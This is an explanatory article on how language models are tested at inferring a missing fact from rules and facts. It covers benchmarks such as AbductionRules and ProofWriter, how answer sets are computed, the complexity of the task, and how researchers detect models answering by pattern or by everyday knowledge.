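# Inferring a missing fact from rules and facts: how language models are tested and how invented justifications are found

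## What it means to find a missing fact

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, is reasoning from an observation or a conclusion back to something that would account for it, as when a doctor infers a disease from a patient's symptoms. Researchers test language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) on a small, exact version of abduction. They give the model some facts and rules in plain English and a conclusion that does not yet follow from them, and the model must name a fact that would make it follow. The English sentences are based on logical formulas, so a computer can check the answer without anyone having to judge whether it sounds plausible.

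*AbductionRules* (Young, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a collection of such puzzles, includes a typical example. Thirteen facts describe four animals. The squirrel is quiet, nice and kind. The leopard is slow, boring and angry, and it attacks the squirrel. The dog is adorable, small and cute. The crocodile is heavy and awful, and it likes the dog. There are also six rules with three conditions each, including one that anything smart, kind and quiet is also round. The task is to find the missing fact that would make the squirrel round. The squirrel is already kind and quiet, so the answer is "The squirrel is smart."

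Deduction, induction and abduction each fill a different gap in this argument. Someone who knows the rule and knows that the squirrel is smart, kind and quiet can deduce that it is round. Someone who sees several smart, kind, quiet animals that are all round may infer the rule by induction. Abduction starts from the rule and the fact that the squirrel is round, and infers that it is smart. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of two friends who fell out badly and whom somebody later sees jogging together. The natural inference is that they have made up, but it is no longer convincing once we learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle.

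The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction" and gave it a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces. Someone observes a surprising fact; if A were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. The schema fits the puzzle well if the surprising fact is "the squirrel is round" and A is "the squirrel is smart". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot describe how anyone comes by a new idea, since A already appears in the second premise. His objection is a serious problem for an account of scientific discovery, but it matters much less for the squirrel, because the word "smart" already appears in one of the rules and finding A is a search through a limited stock of possible facts.

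Abe et al. (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, call the parts of Peirce's schema the rule, the observation and the hypothesis. They read abduction as recovering the minor premise of a valid syllogism (the premise about the particular case) from the general premise and the conclusion. The squirrel item has the same form, except that its rule has three conditions and the listed facts already meet two of them.

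Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" in another sense, to mean accepting the best of several competing explanations. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, covers both senses by dividing the process into generating hypotheses and selecting among them. It classes AbductionRules under generation, as "knowledge completion", in which the model has to produce a missing piece of knowledge that makes the observation derivable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that, when selecting, the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. This problem doesn't arise in a puzzle with four animals and a few dozen properties, because a program can try every candidate.

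### The task stated formally

A fact is a statement about particular individuals, such as "The squirrel is kind" or "The leopard attacks the squirrel". A rule is a general if-then statement under which anything that meets the conditions also has the property in the conclusion. An item's theory consists of its facts and rules.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) defines "follows from" as in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. A fact follows from a theory if the theory states it, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions all follow from the theory. This definition is recursive, so the conclusion of one rule can meet a condition of another, which allows long proofs. In one of the paper's examples, Charlie is blue and big. Blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. Applying these rules one at a time shows that Charlie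 is kind, then young, then quiet.

Write C for the theory, Q for the target conclusion and ⊨ for "entails", meaning that what stands on the right follows from what stands on the left. At the outset C does not entail Q. The task is to find a fact f such that

f ≠ Q and C ∪ {f} ⊨ Q.

The expression C ∪ {f} means the theory C with the fact f added. Without the condition f ≠ Q, every item could be solved trivially by assuming the target conclusion Q.

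Under this definition, an item need not have exactly one answer. If the target in the squirrel item were "The crocodile is tired", there would be no answer. The only rule that ends in "tired" requires an animal to be fierce, to see the squirrel and to like the dog, and the crocodile meets only the last condition. A single fact cannot supply the other two, so the correct output in Tafjord and colleagues' version of the task is "None".

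Other items have several answers. In one that Tafjord and colleagues print, the target is "Dave is rough", and the rules include that smart people are rough and that young people are smart. They list two answers: "Dave is smart", which needs one rule to reach the target, and "Dave is young", which needs two. "Dave is white" also meets the definition, because the same theory has a rule that all white people are smart. The printed list omits this answer, which shows how easy it is to miss a correct answer when an item looks simple.

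In some versions of the task, the missing fact can either prove or disprove the statement, so that C ∪ {f} entails either Q or its negation. Some items in AbductionRules, for example, require a fact that would disprove the statement. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models for abduction, uses a prompt that requires the model to give exactly one fact, and no rule, that makes the query provably true or provably false. If the model could add rules, it could solve the squirrel problem just by writing "Kind things are round."

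Two further conditions are optional, and benchmarks differ on them. The first is that f must be consistent with C. *Abduction*, Kakas's reference entry on the logical approach, makes this part of the definition. If the theory also contained "The squirrel is not smart", adding "The squirrel is smart" would still trigger the rule and yield "round", but the explanation would contradict the theory. Worse, a contradictory theory entails every statement in classical logic, so a contradiction would "explain" anything. In the squirrel item as printed, the condition doesn't rule out any single positive fact, because the theory contains no negative statements.

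The other optional condition is that no simpler answer exists. Young and colleagues want models to prefer explanations that require fewer unknown facts. If there were a second rule that anything fierce, sleepy and kind is round, then "fierce and sleepy" would also explain the squirrel's shape, but with two assumptions where one is enough. Limiting each answer to one fact already excludes that explanation, but it doesn't help choose between "Dave is smart" and "Dave is young", which are equally short. In that case, Young and colleagues ask for the direct explanation, one rule away from the target, while Tafjord and colleagues ask for every fact that works.

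### Open and closed worlds

Whether a fact counts as missing depends on how we treat statements that are neither in the theory nor implied by it. Under the closed-world assumption, these statements are false. People read railway timetables this way, concluding that there is no 9:40 train if none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, the truth of these statements is unknown. For example, if a friend describes a party without mentioning the weather, we don't know whether it rained.

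On a closed-world reading, the squirrel is not smart, because no fact or rule makes it so, and therefore it is not round either. The question has a definite answer, so there is no missing fact to find. On an open-world reading, both statements are unknown, so one can suppose a missing fact. Tafjord and colleagues use both readings for other tasks but restrict abduction to the open world, because questions there can have unknown truth values.

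The choice between a closed and an open world also changes what "not" means in a rule. Suppose a theory contains the fact that Erin is young and the rule "If someone is young and not kind then they are big", and nothing else bears on whether Erin is kind. In a closed world, failing to prove that she is kind counts as proof that she is not, which logicians call negation as failure. So Erin is big, but adding the fact that she is kind would remove that conclusion. In an open world, it does not follow that Erin is big until something establishes that she is not kind. "Erin is not kind" then fits the definition of a missing fact. Adding a fact in an open world can complete a proof but never undo one, which makes answers much easier to check.

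### The forerunner in logic programming

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. *Abductive logic programming* (Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, 1992) surveyed early work on extending logic programs so that they could form hypotheses as well as draw conclusions. In the standard set-up, as Kakas describes it, an abductive theory consists of a background theory, a list of abducible predicates, and a set of integrity constraints. The abducible predicates are the properties and relations the program may make assumptions about, and the programmer declares them in advance. The integrity constraints are general truths that no assumption may violate.

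One of Kakas's examples closely resembles the squirrel item. The rule is that anyone who is tired and poor is sad, and the known facts are that Ale is a lecturer and is tired. The program has to explain why Ale is sad. The only abducible predicate is "poor", so the program may assume that Ale is poor, and the observation then follows. In another example, a constraint limits what the program may assume. A father is a male parent, and nobody is both male and female. If David is Steve's parent, the program may explain why David is Steve's father by assuming that David is male. It may not assume that Kathy is male to explain why she is Ellen's father, because the background theory includes the fact that Kathy is female.

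Kakas gives two reasons for declaring the hypotheses in advance. Without a declaration, an observation could explain itself or another observation without a deeper reason, and a program could introduce a new general theory unrelated to the given one. Items written for language models generally have no such declaration. The clause f ≠ Q rules out the crudest self-explanation, and requiring a fact rules out new theories, but any other fact the vocabulary can express is allowed. "Dave is smart" therefore counts as a full answer to why Dave is rough, even though it is only one step away and one might ask why he is smart. A programmer who wanted a deeper explanation could leave "smart" off the list of abducibles.

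### Supposing a fact and inventing one

To find a missing fact, a language model has to propose a statement that the theory does not contain. In most tasks, a statement with no support in the source is an error, but here a checker that flagged every unsupported statement would flag every correct answer.

Whether a supposition is legitimate or an error depends on how the argument presents it. In Tafjord and colleagues' account of proof in an open world, every fact is either stated in the theory or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions the proof has already established. A justification for an abductive answer may also contain the hypothesis, provided that the model presents it as a hypothesis. By this standard, a justification can go wrong in four ways, which the squirrel item illustrates.

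| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The supposed fact does not complete the proof | "Suppose the squirrel is furry. Then it is round." | With "furry" added, "round" still does not follow. |
| The justification passes off an extra fact as given | "The crocodile likes the dog and sees the squirrel, so if it were fierce it would be tired." | No sentence in the theory has the crocodile seeing the squirrel. |
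| The justification uses a rule that is not in the list | "Nice animals are smart, and the squirrel is nice." | No rule in the list has "smart" as its conclusion. |
| The justification misstates or misapplies a real rule | "Smart, kind things are round." | The rule also requires the thing to be quiet. |

A logic program can detect a failed supposition from the answer alone. This solver check adds the proposed fact to the theory and tests whether the target conclusion follows. It can miss the other faults, which lie in the reasoning around the answer. One example is the justification "The squirrel is quiet, kind and furry, so if it were smart it would be round." The answer is right and passes the check, but "furry" is an invented fact: the theory does not state or imply it, and the model has not offered it as the hypothesis. The argument does not need "furry" to reach its conclusion. In the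 crocodile example, the argument depends on the invented fact, since without it one more fact would not seem to be enough. Measuring how often models commit such faults requires checking the justification as well as the answer.

It can be hard to tell whether a justification contains an invented fact. "Since the squirrel is smart, it is round" takes it as given that the squirrel is smart, but if the model then gives "The squirrel is smart" as its missing fact, the assumption has been declared, if clumsily. If the justification also relies on a second, undeclared assumption, it still contains an invented fact. The wording of a rule can also mislead a checker. One rule in the item begins "All animals that are obese", although the theory never states that the crocodile is an animal. In the underlying logic the rule applies to anything, and the word "animals" only varies the English. If a justification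 includes the statement that the crocodile is an animal, the addition is harmless, but a strict comparison with the listed facts would count it as an invention.

Errors with rules, together called rule citation errors, include one that occurs only in abduction. The model finds the missing fact by working backwards from "round" to "smart". To justify it soundly, the model should then suppose that the squirrel is smart and reason forwards. The error is to present the backward step as a proof, concluding that the squirrel is smart from the fact that it is round. The rule only allows inference from its conditions to its conclusion, and the list does not exclude other causes of roundness.

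Stating an assumption openly can even help when a model has relied on a hidden one. Tafjord and colleagues note that models sometimes answer questions using knowledge from earlier training that appears nowhere in the text. They suggest using abduction to find the unstated fact that the answer depends on, and then writing out a full proof that includes it. The fact is still unsupported, but a reader can now see it and dispute it.

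*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduces ART, a dataset with a different kind of task. In one example, Jenny leaves a window open a crack and comes home to a mess, and the model picks the likelier of two stories about what happened in between, using whatever it knows about windows and burglars. In the squirrel item, the model may not use such background knowledge. Every premise must come from the theory, except the one fact that the model openly supposes.

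## Building an item and computing every correct answer

To build missing-fact items, researchers have a program compose a small theory in a formal language, use a theorem prover (software that works out what follows from given statements) to find the answers, and then turn everything into English with sentence templates. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced this kind of synthetic theory in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, where they trained language models to judge statements true or false. ProofWriter and AbductionRules, the two founding collections of missing-fact items, build on that work. Tafjord and colleagues use a program to search for every answer in ProofWriter, while Young and colleagues design each theory in AbductionRules to have only one answer.

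### Testing every possible fact

A random generator produces the theories. In the Allen Institute for AI's *ruletaker*, a re-engineered version of the program used for the 2020 work, the user supplies a grammar with a probability for each building block. The example grammar has ten animals, ten properties such as "kind" and "rough", and six relations such as "chases". Seven facts in ten relate two animals, and the rest give one animal a property. A rule is equally likely to have one or two conditions. The example settings give each theory 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 8 rules.

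The procedure doesn't check whether theories make sense, so some are odd. The theory about Dave in the previous section twice states the rule that all smart people are rough, and a sample theory in the *ruletaker* repository has a rule that red things are red. The logic is still exact. In another sample, the lion likes the cow, anything that likes the cow is cold, and cold things are nice, and the prover confirms in two steps that the lion is nice. The program stores each statement as a formula, an English sentence and a line of code for the prover, so the answer key never depends on how anyone reads the English.

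Tafjord and colleagues turn such theories into abduction items as follows:

1. The program lists every fact and every possible target conclusion that the theory's vocabulary can express.
2. For each target that the theory does not already prove, it adds one candidate fact at a time and lets the prover test whether the target now follows.
3. It collects all the facts that pass, leaving out the target itself.
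4. It translates the target and the collected facts into English. If no fact passed, the answer is "None".

The web page where Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released the data has an example small enough to count by hand. Its theory includes three animals (a cow, a dog and a rabbit), two properties (big and blue) and three relations (needs, sees and chases). That makes 6 possible facts about properties and 27 about relations, since an animal can also need, see or chase itself. With negations, there are 66. Testing every candidate against every conclusion takes at most 66 × 66 = 4,356 proofs. The Allen Institute for AI reports an average proving time of about 0.026 seconds for a sample run, and at that speed all the proofs would take under two minutes. The target in the example is "The dog chases the dog". Under one rule, anything big chases the dog, so the missing fact is "The dog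 is big".

The same small theory shows how rarely a target has an answer other than "None". The theory states seven of the 33 positive facts and implies two more, leaving 24 possible positive targets. A single fact can complete only one of these, "The dog chases the dog", so the correct output for the other 23 is "None". If the released sets contained every unprovable statement, a model could score well by always answering "None". But the five randomly generated sets contain, on average, only about five to eight questions per theory. In the test portion of D3-Ab, the set on which Tafjord and colleagues train their model, about 30% of questions have the answer "None".

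| Set | Theories | Questions | Mean answers per question | Most answers | Longest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0-Ab | 18,011 | 85,705 | 0.8 | 15 | 6 |
| D1-Ab | 10,448 | 49,808 | 0.8 | 12 | 7 |
| D2-Ab | 7,092 | 37,245 | 0.9 | 11 | 6 |
| D3-Ab | 5,633 | 34,915 | 1.1 | 11 | 8 |
| D5-Ab | 4,362 | 35,213 | 1.2 | 9 | 11 |
| Birds-Electricity-Ab | 140 | 3,940 | 0.24 | 4 | 4 |

The number in a set's name is the greatest depth of reasoning in the true-or-false questions from which the set was derived. The abductive proofs can go deeper, because the added fact may trigger a chain of rules that did not apply before. The last set uses theories that people wrote about birds and simple electrical circuits.

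The mean of 1.1 for D3-Ab counts every question with the answer "None" as zero. Test questions that have at least one answer average about 1.5, and some have as many as 11. In the D3-Ab test portion, 65% of the answers are one rule away from the target, 23% are two rules away, and only about 2% are four or five rules away.

An exhaustive search should find every correct answer, but the printed Dave item is missing one of them. It is worth recomputing the answers before scoring models on these sets.

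### One answer by construction

Young and colleagues avoid the search. They started from PARARULE Plus, a collection of true-or-false items that Qiming Bao released in 2021, and replaced each label with the one fact that would prove or disprove the target (which they call the observation). They also changed the rules from one condition to three. In each AbductionRules theory, some individual meets exactly two of a rule's conditions, and the model has to name the third. No two theories in a set may give the same properties to the same individuals. This restriction made the sets smaller, so they added individuals to compensate.

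Another of their items shows why the answer is unique. Eleven facts describe four people, and Fiona is high, strong and heavy. The target is "Fiona is huge". Three of the twelve rules end in "huge":

- Things that are big, high and strong are huge. Fiona lacks only "big".
- Things that are thin, big and strong are huge. Fiona lacks "thin" and "big".
- Things that are poor, small and nice are huge. Fiona lacks all three.

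The label is "Fiona is big". The second and third rules are distractor rules: they lead to the target, but adding a single fact cannot complete them. Young and colleagues add such rules to make the items harder. The twelve rules have only four different conclusions ("huge", "smart", "short" and "imperfect"), and none of these is a condition of any rule, so the rules cannot be chained and every proof is one step long. An exhaustive search of the kind used for ProofWriter would return the same single fact, but the generator doesn't need one, because it builds the item by leaving a particular condition unmet.

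### A worked example with a contradiction

The next item is invented for illustration. Unlike the squirrel and Fiona items, it has a rule with a negative conclusion.

- Facts: Dax is wet. Dax is cold.
- Rule 1: Wet and old things are grey.
- Rule 2: Grey and cold things are slow.
- Rule 3: Tired things are old.
- Rule 4: Heavy and loud things are slow.
- Rule 5: Tired things are not wet.
- Target: Dax is slow.

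A person would probably solve this by backward search, starting from the target and looking for rules that end in it. Rule 2 ends in "slow" and requires something grey and cold. Dax is cold, so "Dax is grey" would complete the proof. "Grey" is the conclusion of Rule 1, which requires something wet and old. Dax is wet, so "Dax is old" would also complete it. "Old" is the conclusion of Rule 3, so "Dax is tired" works too. No rule ends in "tired", so this branch stops.

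Rule 4 also ends in "slow", but it requires Dax to be both heavy and loud. The theory states neither, and no rule concludes either, so adding only "Dax is heavy" or only "Dax is loud" fails. Counting unmet conditions is not enough to rule out a single-fact answer, because one fact can sometimes meet both. If two more rules made tired things heavy and tired things loud, for example, "Dax is tired" would meet both conditions. A backward search has to allow for this, whereas an exhaustive search covers it automatically. The exhaustive search is short here because eight properties, one individual and two signs (positive and negative) give 16 candidates.

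If we add "Dax is tired", Rule 3 makes Dax old, Rule 1 makes Dax grey and Rule 2 makes Dax slow. But Rule 5 also makes Dax not wet, which contradicts the theory's statement that Dax is wet, a fact Rule 1 needs for the proof. "Dax is tired" therefore belongs in the answer set only if the designer doesn't require consistency. Other conditions change the set further.

| Conditions on the missing fact | Answer set |
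|---|---|
| It makes the target follow | slow, grey, old, tired |
| It also differs from the target | grey, old, tired |
| It also contradicts nothing in the theory | grey, old |
| It is also only one rule away from the target | grey |

Tafjord and colleagues apply the conditions in the second row and state no consistency condition. Their open-world theories contain negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, so their sets could include an item like this one, and "tired" would be correct by their definition. A model that rejected "tired" because of the contradiction would lose credit even though it had reasoned carefully.

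Without a consistency condition, the set of correct answers also depends on the prover's logic. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so "Dax is not wet" and "Dax is not cold" would each count as explaining why Dax is slow, because each contradicts a stated fact. A prover that only applies rules from their conditions to their conclusions would reject both, because no rule leads from "not wet" or "not cold" to "slow". With the condition, both kinds of prover give the same answers here, "grey" and "old".

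The simplest way to test for consistency is to add the candidate, derive everything that follows and check whether any statement appears with its negation. This catches "tired", but it can miss contradictions that appear only when you consider separate cases. Suppose that old, loud things are not wet and that old things that are not loud are not wet. If Dax is old, Dax cannot be wet, whether loud or not. But the prover can derive neither that Dax is loud nor that Dax is not loud, so it applies neither rule and misses the contradiction if Dax is also said to be wet.

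A full test checks whether any assignment of true and false to all the statements satisfies the theory and the new fact. In the worst case this is slow. *ruletaker*'s rule language, with negation, can express any 3SAT problem, a standard hard problem about satisfying many small constraints at once. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) uses this to show that testing satisfiability in the language is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all theories as they grow. Any solver can run the test immediately on five rules about Dax.

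This problem does not arise in theories without negation. If every rule has only positive conditions and one positive conclusion, the theory is consistent with any set of positive facts, as *Compilability of Abduction* points out. The squirrel and Fiona items use theories of this kind.

A preference for the lowest-cost explanation cannot replace the condition that excludes the target. In the problems that *Modeling Variations of First-Order Horn Abduction in Answer Set Programming* (2015) treats, a program may always assume what it is supposed to explain, and the main aim is to find the explanation with the lowest cost. If cost means the number of assumed facts, this preference does not help with Dax, because "slow" and "grey" each count as one assumed fact.

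### What the designer decides

A collection with one answer per item is easier to mark, but the designer has to make sure that no other answers exist. If the Dax item had "grey" as its only accepted answer, a model that replied "old" would be marked wrong even though "old" makes the target follow and contradicts nothing. AbductionRules avoids this problem by keeping the conclusion of one rule from meeting a condition of another.

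Young and colleagues prefer direct explanations. For example, they would rather a model answer that plants are green because chlorophyll is green than go on to explain why chlorophyll is green. Someone who wants to know more can apply abduction again. For Dax, repeated abduction gives "grey", then "old" as the reason for "grey", then "tired" as the reason for "old". The contradiction appears only at the third step, so a system that explains one step at a time must keep checking its explanations against the whole theory.

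Tafjord and colleagues ask for every answer, which tests both how thoroughly a model searches the theory and how deeply it can reason. "Tired" leads to "slow" through "old" and "grey", so "old" and "grey" are also correct answers, and they require fewer steps. If one answer were enough, a model that only ever looks one rule back from the target would find "grey" and get full credit on an item meant to require three steps.

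A list of abducible predicates, as in abductive logic programming, can single out a deep answer. If the list contains only properties that no rule concludes, it excludes "grey" and "old". The only correct answer is then "tired" if contradictions are acceptable and "None" if they are not.

In AbductionRules, some fact always works, so a model can look for a rule that concludes the target and has two of its three conditions met, then name the third. When "None" is a possible answer, the model must also rule out every other way to reach the target. If Rule 2 were missing from the Dax item, no single fact would make Dax slow, and "Dax is heavy" would be a tempting wrong answer.

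Negation makes items richer, but it doubles the number of candidates and introduces the contradictions described above. In a closed world, where anything that can't be proved counts as false, it can also leave a theory without a definite meaning. For example, under the rules "Dax is heavy if Dax is not loud" and "Dax is loud if Dax is not heavy", Dax could be heavy and not loud, or loud and not heavy, and the rules don't determine which.

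Tafjord and colleagues found that a bug had let some theories with such loops into the original data. They also found rules such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", whose truth depends on everyone the theory might be about, and explicit negative statements, which have no use in a closed world. They regenerated the theories that contained negation, keeping negative facts and conclusions only in the open-world sets, where they are useful. The Allen Institute for AI reports that its newer prover stops with an error when given one of the faulty theories. This is the right behaviour for building an answer key, because a theory with two possible readings has no single correct set of answers.

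### Why one fact is cheap to find and several are not

If an answer is limited to one fact, there can be no more tests or answers than there are facts the vocabulary can express. Each test is also quick. The prover applies the rules to the facts it has until nothing new appears, and it soon stops because the number of facts it can derive is limited. It can treat "wet" and "not wet" as unrelated labels while it applies the rules, then compare them afterwards if the designer requires consistency.

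The number of combinations rises steeply when an answer may contain several facts. The 66 candidates in the item about the cow, the dog and the rabbit form 2,145 pairs, 45,760 triples and nearly nine million sets of five. At 0.026 seconds per test, the pairs take about a minute, the triples about 20 minutes and the sets of five more than two and a half days. There can also be too many correct answers to list. If a target depends on 20 conditions, and either of two facts could supply each one, there are more than a million explanations with no superfluous facts.

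These figures only show that trying every combination is slow, and a cleverer method might exist. Researchers in computational complexity have studied whether one does. In the version of the problem that Zanuttini (2011) uses in *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction*, there is a knowledge base Σ, a query α and a set A of variables about which one may make assumptions. An explanation is a set E of positive or negative statements about the variables in A such that

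Σ ∧ E is satisfiable and Σ ∧ E ⊨ α.

The first condition is consistency, and the second is that the target follows. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob published the main results on this problem in 1995. As Zanuttini restates them, how hard it is to decide whether any explanation exists depends on the form of the theory.

For unrestricted formulas, the question is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly, even when finding one is hard. In unrestricted logic, even checking a proposed explanation is hard, because it requires showing that no assignment of true and false makes the theory and the explanation true and the target false. The result holds even if assumptions can use any variable that does not appear in the target, which is close to the rule in these benchmarks that anything except the target is allowed.

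The question is NP-complete for Horn theories, which consist of rules with positive conditions and a positive conclusion, together with prohibitions such as "Nothing is both wet and dry". Following the rules and checking for violations is quick, so the difficulty is in choosing assumptions that jointly produce the target without breaking a prohibition. This result applies when the assumptions must come from a restricted list.

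If there are no prohibitions, the theory is a definite Horn theory, and the question becomes easy for a positive target. Positive assumptions can never clash, so a program can make all the permitted ones at once. If the target still doesn't follow, no explanation exists. If it does, the program goes through the assumptions one at a time and drops each one if the target still follows without it. Zanuttini credits this trimming procedure to Selman and Levesque (1990).

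Trimming leaves no superfluous facts, but it may not leave the smallest possible explanation, because the result can depend on the order in which the program tries to drop facts. For example, if Rule 5 is removed from the Dax theory so that nothing negative remains, and the program may assume "heavy", "loud" and "old", then all three together prove that Dax is slow. If the program drops "old" first, "heavy" and "loud" are still enough by Rule 4, but it can drop neither of them and ends with two facts. If it drops "heavy" first, the proof still works through "old", so it can also drop "loud" and ends with one fact.

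Finding the smallest explanation is hard even without prohibitions. Suppose a target needs many properties, and each permitted assumption yields several of them through simple rules. Finding the fewest assumptions is then the same as choosing the smallest team whose members together have every skill a job requires. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

*Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports that for definite Horn theories, finding one explanation without superfluous facts is easy, but deciding whether a particular fact belongs to any such explanation is NP-complete.

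*Complexity of Reasoning with Cardinality Minimality Conditions* (2023) shows exactly how hard it is to decide whether a particular fact belongs to a smallest explanation. For Horn theories the problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᴾ. Roughly, a program with access to a solver for NP problems could find the smallest explanation's size by binary search, using the solver to check whether an explanation with at most k facts exists. It would then use the solver once more to check whether an explanation of that size contains the fact. For unrestricted theories the problem is complete for Θ₃ᴾ, and the solver would have to handle problems in Σ₂ᴾ.

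Requiring consistency adds prohibitions such as "nothing is both wet and not wet", which turn an open-world theory with negation from a definite Horn theory into a Horn theory with prohibitions. Deciding whether any explanation exists then goes from easy to NP-complete if the model may combine several facts from a fixed list. If it may add only one fact, each test needs just one more comparison step to look for a contradiction among the derived statements.

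## Preventing answers by pattern or by everyday knowledge

A model can name the right missing fact without working through the rules. If a generator always writes the unmet condition last, a model can learn to copy the last condition. If the rules match common knowledge about families, the model can answer from that knowledge. A solver check accepts both answers because they are correct. Researchers detect such shortcuts by changing the items so that the shortcut stops working but the logic stays the same, then checking whether scores fall.

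### Regularities in the items

Young and colleagues built AbductionRules in four levels, each meant to remove a regularity that a model could exploit at the level before.

1. Fixed order: every sentence and every property has a constant position.
2. Shuffled: the sentences come in random order.
3. Rephrased: each rule takes one of 16 sentence forms and one of six orders for its three conditions, which gives 96 wordings. The missing condition can now come first, second or third.
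4. Distractor rules: each rule gets two altered copies with the same conclusion. One copy swaps a condition that the individual meets for one it doesn't meet, and the other swaps all three conditions. Rules about relations between animals, such as "attacks the squirrel", get no copies.

The first two levels exist only for animals, and the last two for both animals and people. Young and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an openly available language model from Google, on each set separately and tested every model on every set. They also trained two models on a pair of sets, one from each domain. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

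| Trained on | Animals, fixed order | Animals, shuffled | Animals, rephrased | Animals, distractors | People, rephrased | People, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, fixed order | 100 | 99.3 | 48.0 | 28.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Animals, shuffled | 100 | 100 | 37.7 | 23.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Animals, rephrased | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Animals, distractors | 92.6 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
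| People, rephrased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25.6 |
| People, distractors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.8 | 100 |
| People, distractors + animals, fixed order | 100 | 100 | 76.7 | 85.5 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Animals, distractors + people, rephrased | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

The scores of 0% overstate the failure to transfer. Models trained only on animal items tended to write "The Bob is small", which exact-match scoring marks wrong. The model trained on rephrased animal items scores 66.4% on rephrased people items, instead of 0%, if an answer only has to name the right property.

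The top row shows the clearest sign of a shortcut. Reordering the sentences barely lowers the score of the model trained on the simplest items, but rephrasing them halves it, and distractor rules lower it further. Young and colleagues conclude that the model exploits the structure of its training set. If it only copied the last condition of a rule mentioning the target, its score would fall by a factor of three when the conditions were reordered, and by another factor of three when each target had three rules. The actual factors are 2.1 and 1.7, so they infer that the model also has some general ability at abduction.

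The first half of this argument shows little, because a score of 48% is close to the 50% that a model would get by finding the right rule, ruling out one of the two conditions already met and guessing between the remaining two. That takes some attention to the facts, but it is far from following the rule.

The second half doesn't work, because the distractor rules reveal too much of the answer. The Fiona item from the previous section has the form of the fourth level. The missing property, "big", also appears in one of the two distractor rules, so it is in two of the three rules for "huge". A model that picked one of the three at random and copied its last condition would be right two times in nine, compared with one in three before. Accuracy should therefore drop by a factor of 1.5, not 3, and the model's actual drop is slightly larger than 1.5.

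The same feature creates a new shortcut. A model can solve the Fiona item by finding a property that appears in two of the rules for "huge" and is not already a fact about Fiona, without checking whether any rule has its other two conditions met. This shortcut also gives the right answer for the other three conclusions in the item, but it fails at the third level, where each conclusion has a single rule. It may partly explain why the model trained on people items with distractor rules scores only 26.8% on the supposedly easier items without them, less than it would get by choosing one of the rule's three conditions at random. Young and colleagues also attribute part of such drops to overtraining on the distractor rules.

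Training on two domains largely removes the problem. The model in the bottom row was trained with distractor rules only in the animal items, yet it scores 99.8% on people items that contain them. It also does well on items without distractor rules, so it can't depend on repeated properties alone. This is good evidence that a technique learned with one vocabulary carries over to another. But both vocabularies were in its training data, all the items come from one generator, and a shortcut that works at every level would produce the same near-perfect scores.

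AbductionRules follows PARARULE Plus in grouping related words and giving each individual properties from only one group. This may give models at least one way to answer by pattern. In one example, Fiona is high, strong and heavy, and the rules for "huge" mention five properties that she lacks: big, thin, poor, small and nice. Anyone could guess "big" without applying the rules, because it is the only one of the five that resembles the properties she has.

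### Replacing words with symbols

Renaming things is the remedy for this second kind of shortcut. The meanings of words don't affect a logic program's output, so replacing "big" with "e7" throughout an item leaves the answer set the same except for the new name. If a model's score changes after the renaming, the words themselves affected its answers.

*Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applied this to family trees. Each tree has 26 people, roughly 35 basic facts about who is whose parent and who is male or female, and rules that define 28 further relations, such as aunt or great-grandmother. The symbol version replaces "parent" and the other relation names with "r1", "r2" and so on.

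In their abductive task, the model receives a statement that already follows from the theory, such as that Laura is Fabian's mother, and must select the one rule and the few facts that explain it. This amounts to finding a proof rather than a missing fact. An answer counts only if it exactly matches a correct proof.

| Model and prompt | Ordinary words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no worked examples | 27.3% | 25.0% |
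| GPT-4, no worked examples, told to think step by step | 33.4% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4, worked examples with reasoning | 69.2% | 44.2% |
| Logic program | 100% | 100% |

The 25-point drop with worked examples suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on knowing what "mother" and "aunt" mean. Without examples, it did badly on both versions, so the small drop doesn't show that it reasoned abstractly. On smaller trees, where it could do more of the task without examples, the gap reappeared, with scores of 59.8% for words and 46.7% for symbols.

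The size of the gap between the word and symbol versions is uncertain because it may depend on the notation. Tang and colleagues wrote the word version in English and the symbol version in logical notation, because models did best with those formats. In a deduction test of ChatGPT on one tree, the gap was 20 points when both versions were in English and 9 points when both were in logical notation.

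Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules from a true-or-false deduction test on one family tree. GPT-4 scored 90.4% without the rules and 90.0% with them, because it already knew these rules about families. When symbols replaced the words and the rules were kept, it scored 67.6%. When the researchers instead shuffled the real words, so that "parent" became "brother" and "female" became "male", GPT-4 scored 73.4%, and ChatGPT scored 48.9%, about what guessing would give.

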